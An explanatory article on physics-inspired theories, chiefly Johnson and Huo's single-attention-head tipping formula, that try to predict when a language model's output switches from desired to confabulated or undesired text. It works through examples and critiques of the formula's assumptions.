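# Physics-Inspired Theories of Sudden Shifts Into Confabulation in Language Models

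## What confabulation, attention and phase transitions are

Physics-inspired theories of confabulation treat a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time, as a physical system whose state can change abruptly. Their central question is whether a formula can predict when a model will switch from correct to false output. The best-known attempt is *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University. They wrote that no science predicts when a system such as ChatGPT will start producing bad output partway through a response, and they derived an exact formula for when this happens in one basic component of such systems. Other researchers look for abrupt changes as they increase the randomness of a model's word choice.

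### Confabulation and its neighbours

Confabulation is fluent model output that is false or unsupported but presented as true. Most of the literature calls it hallucination. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The word comes from medicine, where it means filling gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive, as some patients with brain damage do.

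Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five large conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose a stricter vocabulary. They do not count an error as a hallucination if it follows a hedge such as "I am not sure, but maybe", because the hedge warns the reader. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording, instruction or decoding setting produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" only if none does. The physics theories need a wider sense of "confabulation". In Johnson and Huo's formula the timing of the shift depends on the prompt, so if the formula is right, many of the errors it describes should go away when the user rewords the question.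 Kim and colleagues would class those errors as semantic illusions.

Repetition is a different failure. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes it as a hard-to-escape state in which a model keeps producing the same or nearly the same tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces the literature on it back to 2018 and notes its link with low randomness in word choice. Repeated text can still be accurate. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a model repeated one sentence pattern until it hit the length limit on all 27 of its synthetic test inputs, yet the figures it repeated came mostly from the source document. The distinction matters for the tipping theories because one of their illustrations from a full language model, GPT-2, shows one repeated phrase giving way to another.

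Accurate instructions for something dangerous are harmful but are not confabulation, and NIST lists dangerous, violent or hateful content as a separate risk. Off-topic text is less clear-cut, because NIST counts output that diverges from the prompt as confabulation. Huo and Johnson (2025), in *Capturing AI's Attention*, go further and equate hallucination with output completely unrelated to the prompt. Taken literally, that definition excludes the typical case, an answer on the right subject with a wrong fact in it.

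All of these tend to be grouped under one label. "Bad" output in the *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper covers the wrong, the misleading, the irrelevant and the dangerous. That paper wrote G for good output and B for bad, while later papers by the same pair write B for desired output and D for undesired output. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) say that the two symbols can stand for whatever notions of good and bad a user cares about. The labels can be this general because the algebra works on vectors and has no term for truth. If the labels were swapped, the same formula would predict a shift from falsehood to truth. Evidence that output can switch therefore doesn't show that it switches into confabulation, or that anyone can forecast the switch.

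### How a transformer produces one token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The model learns each token's starting vector, called its embedding, during training. To compare two vectors, it multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, which gives their dot product. The dot product is large when the arrows are long and point in the same direction.

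The tipping theories start from the attention head, the part of a transformer that mixes in information from earlier tokens. The head takes the vector of the latest token (the query, $q$) and computes its dot product with a vector for every token so far (the keys, $k_i$). An operation called softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}$$

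The head uses these weights to average the tokens' vectors (the values, $v_i$) into a context vector, $c = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The physics papers also call the context vector a compass needle or a magnetization. In a real model, trained matrices first produce separate query, key and value vectors from each token, and the head scales down the dot products before the softmax. The simplest version skips both steps.

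*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives vectors small enough to check by hand. Its vocabulary has four symbols, three of which matter here: a neutral A, a desired B and an undesired D. If the text so far is A B B, a prompt A followed by two desired outputs, then the latest token, B, supplies the query.

| Token | Vector | Dot product with B | Attention weight | Final score |
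|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.383, −0.321) | 0.314 | 0.259 | 0.297 |
| B | (0.820, 0) | 0.672 | 0.371 for each of two | 0.580 |
| D | (0.866, 0.500) | not in the text yet | none | 0.571 |

The weights give a context vector of (0.707, −0.083), and each candidate's final score is its dot product with that vector. B scores 0.009 higher than D.

The decoding rule then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, which here is B. Random sampling instead divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature, applies a second softmax to turn them into probabilities, and draws a token at random. At temperature 1 in this example, B and D would each come up about 36 per cent of the time and A about 27 per cent. At 0.01, B would come up 71 per cent of the time and D nearly all the rest, and closer to zero the draw becomes greedy decoding. The sampling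 temperature doesn't change the softmax inside the attention head. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its "attention disorder" is an entropy, a measure of how spread out the attention weights are, and is unrelated to random sampling.

The program then appends the chosen token and repeats the step on the longer text. Johnson and Huo's formula predicts $n^*$, the number of B's that appear before D takes the lead.

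A working model stacks up a great deal more than this. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with many heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what connects them, the residual stream: a running vector at each token position that starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its result. Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Layer normalization (LN) rescales the vectors before these operations so that their size stays within bounds. Johnson and Huo write the work of layer $t$ at the latest position $n$ as

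$$r_n^{(t)} = r_n^{(t-1)} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{(t,h)}\big(\{\mathrm{LN}(r_i^{(t-1)})\}_{i=1,\dots,n}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r_n^{(t-1)})\big)$$

where $r$ is the residual stream and the sum runs over the heads $h$. (In the layout that Elhage and colleagues describe, the MLP comes after attention and reads a stream to which attention has already added.) After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the choice goes ahead as in the example.

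The three-token example keeps only one attention head and leaves out most of the model. Elhage and colleagues also left the MLP layers out of the small models they studied, because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they called this a major weakness of their work. The omitted parts also have opposing effects. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how each component responds to a small disturbance and found that attention and the feed-forward network amplify it, while normalization and the residual connections dampen it.

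### Phase transitions and tipping points

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective state of a system with many parts. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains it with a magnet. Each atom in the magnet has a spin, which acts as a tiny magnet. In the simplest model, each spin points either up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. The average of all the spins is the magnetization. It serves as the order parameter, the quantity measured to determine which state the system is in.

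With no outside field, a hot magnet has zero magnetization because its spins point in random directions. Below a critical temperature, they settle mostly up or mostly down. Both states are attractors, patterns that a system falls into and stays in. The starting conditions that lead to an attractor form its basin. (Johnson and Huo use "basin" more loosely, for a group of outputs with similar meaning, which they represent by the average of the outputs' vectors.) At the critical temperature, the hot magnet's single state splits into two. Such a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors is called a bifurcation. If a weak field applied to the cold magnet is turned from up to down, the favoured magnetization jumps from one sign to the other. This kind of jump is called a first-order transition. The transition is called continuous when the order parameter instead grows smoothly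 from zero, as it does when the magnet cools through the critical temperature.

Strictly speaking, a finite magnet cannot undergo a phase transition. Kadanoff argues that the equations for a finite number of spins contain a finite sum of smooth exponentials, which is itself smooth. The average of a single spin follows a gentle S-shaped curve as the field changes. The curve gets steeper with more spins, but becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinitely many. Kadanoff adds that mean-field theory, which replaces the neighbours of each spin by their average, wrongly predicts transitions in small systems. This warning is relevant to language models because Johnson and Huo interpret the context vector as such a mean-field average, taken over a text that may be only a few tokens long.

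A tipping point is the step or setting at which the favoured state changes. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper about the climate, distinguishes three routes to it, and the magnet can illustrate the first two. If the magnet starts out magnetized upward and a downward field slowly grows, the upward state is metastable for a while, meaning that it survives although the downward state is now favoured. In tipping by bifurcation, the field reaches a strength at which the upward state is no longer stable at all, and the magnet flips. In tipping by noise, random jostling from heat flips the magnet earlier. In tipping by rate, conditions change so fast that the system cannot keep up with an attractor that still exists.

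How a system tips affects how well the switch can be forecast. Ashwin and colleagues cite doubts about how reliable the known warning signs are even for bifurcations, and point out that noise can tip a system with no bifurcation nearby. A language model under greedy decoding has no such noise, so the prompt and the trained weights determine when it switches, and someone could in principle compute that moment. At ordinary sampling temperatures, an unlucky draw can produce the first wrong token, so a formula could give the odds of a switch at a given moment but could hardly predict exactly when it will happen.

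"Sudden" also has two meanings in this literature. The first is a jump over time within a single answer. The prompt and settings stay fixed while the model adds tokens, and at some step the content changes. An order parameter for this case is easy to build from the scores. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* uses a quantity that is negative while B leads, positive when D leads and zero at the boundary. The second meaning is a jump as somebody varies a setting, which shows up only in a comparison of many runs. Huo and Johnson give a small example with the prompt THEY ARE and two candidate words, GOOD and EVIL. They move the vector for EVIL through space, and when it crosses a flat boundary, the next word flips from GOOD to EVIL. Experiments that raise the sampling temperature until the text changes character also study this second kind of jump.

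Neither kind of jump implies the other. A model may write nonsense above a certain temperature without having a particular word at which its answers go wrong at normal settings, and an answer may suddenly go wrong at its fortieth token while the settings stay fixed. A third kind of jump happens during training. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) saw fragments of letters give way to coherent words as they trained a 3.6-million-parameter model.

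### Four questions for each theory

One test of a theory is whether it forecasts the change before it happens. A formula that requires tokens from after the switch, or one fitted to answers already marked right and wrong, may explain the change but has not predicted it.

When Johnson and Huo tested their formula on small models, it was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting "bad from the start" would have been right in 13, so the formula beat this simple baseline by three cases.

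A test of the prediction needs to measure the outcome independently. If the same vectors are used to make the forecast and to decide which sentences count as bad, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Labels based on the vectors could also be wrong. In the same study, "The Earth is not flat" has token vectors close to the "flat" basin, although the sentence is true.

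A language model's output can shift into a loop, a true but harmful statement or a change of subject, none of which is in itself confabulation. A formula that forecast loops well would be useful, but it would be a theory of repetition rather than of confabulation.

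## A tipping-point formula derived from one attention head

Johnson and Huo worked out the formula in three papers during 2025. *Capturing AI's Attention*, dated 8 April, rewrote the attention head as a system of magnetic spins. Three weeks later, the *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper gave the first version of the formula. By early September, *Multispin Physics* had restated it in spin notation.

Two journal versions followed in 2026. AIP Advances published the first paper as "Physics of generative AI's atom: Repetition, bias, and beyond", dropping the word "hallucination" from the original title. Johnson and Huo (2026) then presented the tipping argument in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, published in PNAS Nexus. They describe a shift toward "undesirable, misleading or unsafe" text and compare their model to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern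 aviation.

### Tokens as spins

In Huo and Johnson's mapping each token's vector is a spin. Unlike the up-or-down spins of the simplest magnet, it can point in any direction, in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. Physicists describe how two spins affect each other by an energy, which is low when the spins line up and high when they oppose each other. Huo and Johnson take the dot product that the attention head computes for two tokens and put a minus sign in front of it:

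$$H(S_j, S_i) = -\,S_j\, W_{\text{eff}}\, S_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{eff}}$ combines the trained query and key matrices. The numerical examples replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the energy of two tokens is $-S_j \cdot S_i$.

In statistical physics, the Boltzmann distribution makes the probability that a system at temperature $T$ is in a state of energy $H$ proportional to $e^{-H/T}$. With $H = -q\cdot k$ and $T = 1$, this gives exactly the softmax weights of the attention head, so the context vector is a Boltzmann average of the spins in the text. The April paper sums these averages over all tokens' queries, whereas *Multispin Physics* uses only the last token's query, and the tipping formula depends on that choice.

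The mapping is exact, but it only matches two ways of writing the same numbers. A warm magnet fluctuates between arrangements, and its Boltzmann weights give the fraction of time it spends in each. An attention head computes each weight once, with no fluctuation, and Huo and Johnson themselves describe the process as deterministic. Deriving the formula therefore requires no physics beyond the names, and the *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper presents the derivation as secondary school mathematics. The physics does supply a useful picture, in which B and D are two energy levels that can cross.

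Huo and Johnson first used the mapping to explain repetition. They gave a head four tokens with three-dimensional vectors and the prompt ACB. The token D had the highest score at the first step and still had it at the sixth, by which time the context vector pointed more nearly along D. Each D added to the text pulls the context vector toward D, which raises D's score at the next step. (In their example D also has much the longest vector, at 1.52 against 1.05 for the runner-up, and a long vector gives large dot products.)

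In the April paper, the output already changes partway through a response, but from a different cause. Huo and Johnson mixed a small signal for position into each token's vector. As the text grew, the boundary between the words GOOD and EVIL slowly turned, and when it passed over the vector for EVIL, the head switched from writing GOOD to writing EVIL. The derivation of the tipping formula leaves out position, and the output tips only because copies of B accumulate.

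### Deriving the formula

The derivation assumes one attention head, no trained matrices, no position signal and greedy decoding. Suppose the text consists of some prompt tokens $P$ followed by $n$ copies of the desired output B. The last token is a B, so B supplies the query. The head gives each prompt token a weight proportional to $e^{P\cdot B}$ and each B a weight proportional to $e^{B\cdot B}$. If $Z$ is the total of these numbers, the context vector is

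$$c = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_{P} e^{P\cdot B}\,P \;+\; n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B\right]$$

The head writes another B as long as $c\cdot B$ is larger than $c\cdot D$. Both scores contain the same positive factor $1/Z$, so it cannot affect which of them is larger, and it drops out. At the crossing the two scores are equal:

$$\sum_P e^{P\cdot B}\,(P\cdot B) + n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,(B\cdot B) \;=\; \sum_P e^{P\cdot B}\,(P\cdot D) + n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,(B\cdot D)$$

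Collecting the terms that contain $n$ on one side and dividing gives the formula of Johnson and Huo:

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_P \,(P\cdot B - P\cdot D)\,e^{P\cdot B}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B}}$$

Tokens come in whole numbers, so the formula rounds the result up. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours B over D. The denominator measures how strongly each new B favours D over B. A B can favour D only if D's vector extends further along B's direction than B's own vector does.

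For a prompt of a single token A, the formula splits into two factors that are easier to read:

$$n^* = \frac{A\cdot(B-D)}{B\cdot(D-B)} \times e^{-B\cdot(B-A)}$$

The fraction is the number of B's that would be needed to cancel A's preference if the head gave every token the same weight. The exponential, which is the weight of A divided by the weight of one B, corrects for unequal weights. For longer prompts, Johnson and Huo offer the same expression as an approximation, with one net vector representing the whole prompt.

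The formula in the *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper uses different letters (G for good and B for bad) and a different form. Johnson and Huo sum only over the prompt tokens other than the desired token, then subtract $g$, the number of desired tokens in the prompt. The two versions agree because each desired token in the prompt adds exactly −1 to the fraction above.

Since the algebra is exact, the formula must match a step-by-step simulation of the same head. The *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper reports a single numerical case, where both give 10, and supplies notebooks for trying others. This agreement checks the algebra, but it would hold even if real language models behaved quite differently, so only tests on trained models can justify applying the formula to them. "We're not saying this explains everything about these models," Johnson told the science website FirstPrinciples, while arguing that the attention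 head is the "common atom" from which they are all built.

### The ABBBD example

The earlier text A B B was one step of an example from *Multispin Physics*, with A = (0.383, −0.321, 0), B = (0.820, 0, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500, 0). The formula needs four dot products:

- A·B = 0.314
- A·D = 0.171
- B·B = 0.672
- B·D = 0.710

The prompt token A favours B over D by 0.143, and each B favours D over B by 0.038. At equal weight it would take 3.79 B's to cancel one A. But A gets only 0.70 times as much weight as a B, and 3.79 × 0.70 is about 2.65. Rounding up gives $n^* = 3$, so the head should write three B's and then D. Running the head one token at a time gives the same answer:

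| B's written so far | A's share of attention | Score of B | Score of D | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.314 | 0.171 | B |
| 1 | 0.411 | 0.525 | 0.488 | B |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.580 | 0.571 | B |
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.608 | D |

Both scores rise throughout, but D's rises faster. At the crossing, D leads by less than 0.004. Once the head has written one D, that D supplies the next query and shifts the context vector toward D, which increases the lead to 0.085. The output then continues as ABBBDDD and so on.

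Johnson and Huo also give the longer prompt ACCA, with C = (0, 0, 0.500). This C is at right angles to B and D, so its dot products with them are zero, and so are its terms in the numerator. A appears twice, so its term is counted twice. The ratio becomes 5.29, and $n^* = 6$.

The prediction can be very sensitive to the vectors, because the denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers. Lowering D's first coordinate by about 4 per cent, from 0.866 to 0.830, raises the ratio from 2.65 to 13.4, so the output tips after 14 B's instead of three. At 0.820 the denominator reaches zero and the output never tips. The scaling inside real attention heads also changes the count. A head in GPT-2 divides its dot products by 8 before the softmax, which Johnson and Huo include in the exponentials as an effective temperature. In this example, that scaling would change the ratio to 3.62 and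 move the tip to the fourth B. Predicting the exact step therefore requires more accurate vectors than predicting whether the output tips at all.

### Immediate, delayed and no tipping

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) distinguish three cases: the output is undesired from the start, tips after a run of desired output, or never tips. For a one-token prompt, the case depends on two comparisons. Comparing A·B with A·D determines the first output, and comparing B·B with B·D determines whether a run of B's eventually tips to D.

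| First comparison | Second comparison | Sign of the ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A·B > A·D | B·D > B·B | positive | B for $n^*$ steps, then D |
| A·B > A·D | B·D < B·B | negative | B throughout |
| A·B < A·D | B·D > B·B | negative | D from the start |
| A·B < A·D | B·D < B·B | positive | D from the start |

The sign of the ratio is thus a poor guide by itself. A negative value can mean either that the output is bad from the first token or that it never goes bad. The *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper takes a negative value to mean that the output is bad from the first token, which is correct only when B·D is larger than B·B. A positive value can also mislead. In the last row of the table, the head never produces the run of B's that the ratio is supposed to count.

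With longer prompts, the weights at the first step differ from those in the formula, because no B has appeared in the text yet and the last prompt token supplies the query. The formula then holds only if the head begins with B.

Johnson and Huo add the condition that D·D exceeds B·D for the undesired output to persist. A delayed tip always meets this condition, because D·D − B·D equals B·D − B·B plus the squared length of D − B, and both parts are positive. So for a one-token prompt, a head that tips from B to D stays with D. The same inequalities require D's vector to be longer than B's, and in the example the lengths are 1.00 for D and 0.82 for B.

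*Fusion-fission* also includes GPT-2 conversations that shift from undesirable to desirable output. Johnson and Huo attribute these shifts to the same competition with every inequality reversed.

### Attention "spreading thin"

The *Jekyll-and-Hyde* abstract attributes the tipping point to "the AI's attention spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". George Washington University used similar wording in *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), a notice for journalists that describes attention as "stretched too thin", and in *Your Bot is Hallucinating* (2026).

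Mathematically, each new B takes some weight from the tokens before it, because the total is fixed. Each B's share therefore falls as the run goes on, from 0.59 to 0.37 to 0.27 in the example. This doesn't affect the outcome, because all the B's carry the same vector and only their combined share counts. That share rises from 0.59 to 0.81.

The share that matters is the prompt's. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* derives the formula a second time in these terms. With a one-token prompt the context vector is a mixture of A and B, and D takes the lead once A's share of the mixture falls below

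$$a_{\text{crit}} = \frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

In the example this threshold is 0.209. The prompt's share is 0.259 after two B's and falls below the threshold, to 0.189, after three. D extends further than B along the first coordinate, so it would match a text full of B's better than B does. But D's second coordinate is 0.500 and A's is −0.321, so A makes D a worse match. This effect weakens as more B's are added and A's share shrinks. D receives no attention before the tip because it isn't in the text yet.

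For a prompt that favours B, the formula predicts that a longer or more complicated request delays the tipping point, so "stretched too thin" doesn't mean that such a request overloads the model. ACCA spreads the head's attention over more tokens than A does, and the head produces six B's before tipping instead of three.

### What the formula predicts

Johnson and Huo call the tipping point "hard-wired" because the prompt and the training fix every dot product in the formula before the response begins. Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the training fix any language model's response in advance, so this property is not specific to their theory. Their bolder claim is that a handful of dot products can predict the tipping point without running the model. If that holds for full models, a program could give a warning many tokens before the first bad token.

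The formula also implies that users and developers can delay the tip. Unless P·D rises just as fast, raising P·B, the match between the prompt and the desired output, has an especially strong effect because P·B appears in an exponent. Johnson and Huo point out that nobody would see the tip if $n^*$ exceeded the maximum length of a response. Developers could also train the model so that B·B exceeds B·D, which would make B a permanent attractor. Johnson and Huo think that alignment training, the extra training meant to make a model helpful and safe, can do this for particular subjects. They expect that a new subject or a hostile prompt could make B·D exceed B·B again.

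Material in the prompt that matches D better than B should make the tip come sooner. *Competition for attention* illustrates this with the prompt ACCA and slightly different vectors, A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward D, the formula gives $n^* = 1$, compared with 2 without the two C's. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), which leans away from D, the tip comes later. Putting an undesired token in the prompt has an even stronger effect. In the ABBBD example, adding one D to the prompt subtracts about 8 from the ratio, enough to cancel three A's.

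Less intuitively, desired content in the prompt also hastens the tip, by one step for each B, because in the delayed case each B itself favours D. If a user pasted two good sentences into the prompt of the ABBBD example, the head would add only one more before switching to D. Read literally, the formula does not support the common practice of steering a model with examples of good answers, at least when those answers are in the same basin as the output that is about to tip.

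The prediction that drew most public interest is that politeness has a negligible effect on whether or when the output tips. Johnson and Huo argue that "please" and "thank you" have little to do with the subject of a request, so their vectors should be roughly at right angles to those of the substantive good and bad outputs. Their dot products with B and D are then close to zero, and they add almost nothing to the numerator. Polite words do take up a share of attention, but without favouring either side, like the two C's in the first ACCA example.

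The argument depends on where the vectors for polite words lie, which the formula does not determine. In *Multispin Physics*, Johnson and Huo again use politeness as their example of added content, but they give it the vector C = (−0.150, −0.200, 0), which is not at right angles to B and D. The prompt ACCA now produces two tipping points, from A to B and then from B to D. Working through the head with these numbers gives two more A's, then 14 B's, and then D. When C was at right angles to B and D, the same prompt tipped after six B's. A small departure from right angles can therefore more than double the length of the good run, so the claim that politeness has a "negligible" effect needs measurements of trained embeddings.

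The double tip also shows how Johnson and Huo extend the theory to larger vocabularies. In each tip, two tokens swap places at the top of the ranking. The formula applies to each pair in turn, with the text written so far as the new prompt. Johnson and Huo expect more swaps when many tokens share few dimensions.

*Multispin Physics* ends by proposing a way to prevent tips, which Johnson and Huo call gap cooling. The two highest scores come close together just before a tip, so a program could monitor the gap between them and widen it when it gets narrow. They report that this improved performance on a simple GPT-2 benchmark. In the algebra, however, widening the gap favors whichever token is ahead at the time. If the program widened it one token too late in the ABBBD example, it would strengthen D.

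## Where the formula's suddenness comes from and what it leaves out

The algebra behind the formula is correct, so any weakness must lie in its assumptions. The published vectors of the ABBBD example are enough to test several of them by hand. The calculations below use those vectors but do not come from Johnson and Huo's papers.

### Why the undesired vector has to be longer

A run of B's can tip to D only if B·D is larger than B·B. In terms of the vectors' lengths and the angle $\theta$ between them, this means

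$$|D|\cos\theta > |B|$$

D must be longer than B because a cosine is never larger than one. In the example, the angle between them is 30 degrees, so D's length must exceed 0.947, and it is 1.00. If D were shortened to B's length of 0.820 without changing direction, B·D would drop from 0.710 to 0.582, below B·B at 0.672, and the head would keep producing B indefinitely. At 60 degrees, D would have to be more than twice as long as B, and at 90 degrees no length would be enough.

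If all token vectors had the same length, good output could not build up into bad output, because the best match for a text full of B's would be another B. After a longer prompt, the head could still switch right after the first B, because that B becomes the query and shifts attention among the prompt tokens, but further B's would only push the output back toward B. Johnson and Huo attribute the condition to the model's training, but they don't explain why training should give false content longer vectors than true content.

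When a vector stands for a whole basin, its length also depends on how varied the basin's phrases are. The average of several vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them unless they all point the same way. Six vectors of length 1 average to a length of 0.76 if the cosine between each pair is 0.5, and to 0.91 if it is 0.8. A varied list of good phrases and a uniform list of bad ones could therefore make D longer than B, whatever the phrases are about. Johnson and Huo report that their averages are stable when they use larger sets of phrases, which answers part of this worry, but a difference in variety between the two lists would still affect the lengths.

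At first sight, layer normalization seems to rule the mechanism out. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that it places every vector on an ellipsoid, which limits how much their lengths can differ. But normalization acts on the vectors that the layers read, not on the final matrix that scores the candidates for the next token. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes this matrix as a separate linear projection of the final residual stream, and D's vector in it can still be longer than B's. (Some models, including GPT-2, reuse the embedding table for this purpose.)

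The trained matrices inside the head loosen the condition further. The query and key matrices change only the attention weights, so they affect when a tip comes but not whether each B favours D. The value matrix is different, because it changes what each B adds to the context vector. Huo and Johnson include it in their general expression and then set it to the identity. If $v_B$ is what one B adds, and $u_B$ and $u_D$ are the vectors used for scoring, the condition becomes

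$$v_B\cdot u_D > v_B\cdot u_B$$

This doesn't require a longer D. Suppose B and D both have length 0.820 and are still 30 degrees apart, and the value matrix turns every vector by 20 degrees in the direction from B to D. Each B now contributes a vector that lies 20 degrees from B but only 10 degrees from D. The ratio in the formula is 2.80, and the head again writes three B's and then D.

So the length condition applies to the simplified head, not to transformers in general. A test on a trained model should therefore use the model's own value and output matrices, because plain dot products between averaged vectors could give the wrong sign.

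In *Fusion-fission*, Johnson and Huo ran the example through one full transformer block, with ten attention heads, normalization, residual connections and a feed-forward network, from 50 random starting points. All 50 runs tipped, 40 of them at the fifth token, compared with the fourth for the bare head. The residual connection alone brought the tip forward to the second token, and normalization undid that. However, the runs kept the original A, B and D, so D was still the longer vector, and the attention matrices mostly passed their inputs through unchanged, with a little random noise. The simulation shows that the extra components need not prevent a tip when the vectors are already set up for one, but it doesn't test whether training produces such vectors.

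### How greedy decoding produces the jump

The scores in the example don't change as dramatically as in the sudden snap that Johnson and Huo describe. The first B closes most of the gap between D's score and B's, and the step that makes D's score the highest is the smallest of the three.

The output nevertheless changes completely at that step, because greedy decoding ignores the size of the lead. (Marking whole answers as simply right or wrong can make a gradual decline look sudden in much the same way.) Random sampling takes the size into account. The table gives the chance of D in a straight contest with B, for a text in which only B's have followed the prompt:

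| B's so far | Score of D minus score of B | Chance of D at temperature 1 | At 0.01 | At 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.143 | 46% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | −0.037 | 49% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | −0.009 | 50% | 29% | 0.01% |
| 3 | +0.004 | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| Limit of very many | +0.038 | 51% | 98% | nearly 100% |

At temperature 1, nothing noticeable happens at the tipping point. The contest has a 7 per cent chance of producing exactly B, B, B, D, compared with 6 per cent for a fair coin. Even at temperature 0.01, the first D appears at the predicted step in only 41 per cent of runs.

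*Multispin Physics* assumes a sampling temperature smaller than the spacing between the energy levels, and adds that a higher temperature "simply broadens" the transition. The assumption is hard to meet near a crossing, because the spacing there shrinks toward zero. For D to have a 95 per cent chance at the predicted step, the temperature would have to be about 0.0012.

A little randomness blurs the moment of the switch but doesn't stop the new output from taking hold. After D first appears, its lead of 0.085 makes the next D practically certain at temperature 0.01. At temperature 1, D doesn't take hold, because B would still have a 43 per cent chance against D even in a text made up entirely of D's.

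A good reply to all this is that the scores in the example are tiny. A model that gives its first choice a probability of 99 per cent must score it at least 4.6 above the runner-up, more than thirty times the largest gap in the table. Multiplying all scores by 100 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100, so the columns for 0.01 and 0.001 also show the result at temperature 1 for scores 100 or 1,000 times as large. Crossings in real models can therefore be much sharper than the one in the example.

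Johnson and Huo report that the gaps between competing dot products grow by up to 617 times from the first layer to the penultimate one. But they measure these gaps before the final normalization, which removes any growth that comes only from the vectors getting longer.

If the larger numbers come from making every vector longer, the attention weights change too. When every dot product in the example is ten times as large, the ratio falls from 2.65 to 0.11, and the head tips after a single B. A trained model can avoid this because separate matrices set the sizes of the attention scores and the output scores.

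### Whether this is a phase transition

Huo and Johnson call the flat surface on which GOOD and EVIL tie a "phase boundary", in a system with a vocabulary of four words. A physicist might more naturally call it a level crossing. A single spin in a magnetic field at absolute zero points in whichever direction has the lower energy, and it flips abruptly when the field changes sign. That is a real jump, in a system with only one part. Greedy decoding corresponds to absolute zero. At any higher temperature, the spin's average follows the gentle S-shaped curve that Kadanoff describes, and so does the contest between B and D. If $x$ is D's lead and $T'$ the sampling temperature, the chance of D is

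$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/T'}}$$

The curve is steeper for a larger magnet because the spins flip together, so the energy difference between up and down grows with their number. A longer text has no such effect, because the context vector is an average rather than a sum. D's lead stays below 0.038, and its chance at temperature 1 stays below 51 per cent, however many B's the head has produced. A phase transition in the strict sense would require something else to grow, such as the number of layers or the size of the scores, but the one-head derivation keeps both fixed.

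The term may better suit the related question of how very long sampled texts settle. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so such a text might settle either mostly into B or mostly into D, and this split between two outcomes could appear abruptly as the sampling temperature falls, much as it does in a cooling magnet. But this would require each basin to favour itself, and the formula for delayed tipping describes the opposite case, in which B favours D.

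*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* uses a more modest term, "first passage", which means the moment when a moving quantity first crosses a line. The term seems to be the most accurate description of what the formula predicts.

### How small errors change the forecast

The worked example showed how sensitive the forecast is to D's first coordinate. The full pattern is lopsided:

| D's first coordinate | Ratio in the formula | B's before the first D |
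|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 0.883 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 0.866 (published) | 2.65 | 3 |
| 0.849 | 4.39 | 5 |
| 0.830 | 13.4 | 14 |
| 0.823 | 45.3 | 46 |
| 0.820 | none | never tips |

An error of 2 per cent in this number could put the forecast anywhere from two to five, and an error of 5 per cent anywhere from two to 46. In this example, long delays occur only when the formula's denominator is close to zero, which is also when the forecast is least certain. Users would most need a warning in these cases, because a long stretch of good text comes before the first error.

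The scaling of attention adds to the problem. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* gives a continuous estimate of 3.080 for its own example and calls it very close to the three B's observed. The ABBBD vectors give exactly this figure if the head divides its dot products by the square root of the number of dimensions, which is three, before the softmax. The original rule rounds up, so 3.080 means four B's. The paper refers to a difference in counting conventions. A miss by one token would be harmless in practice.

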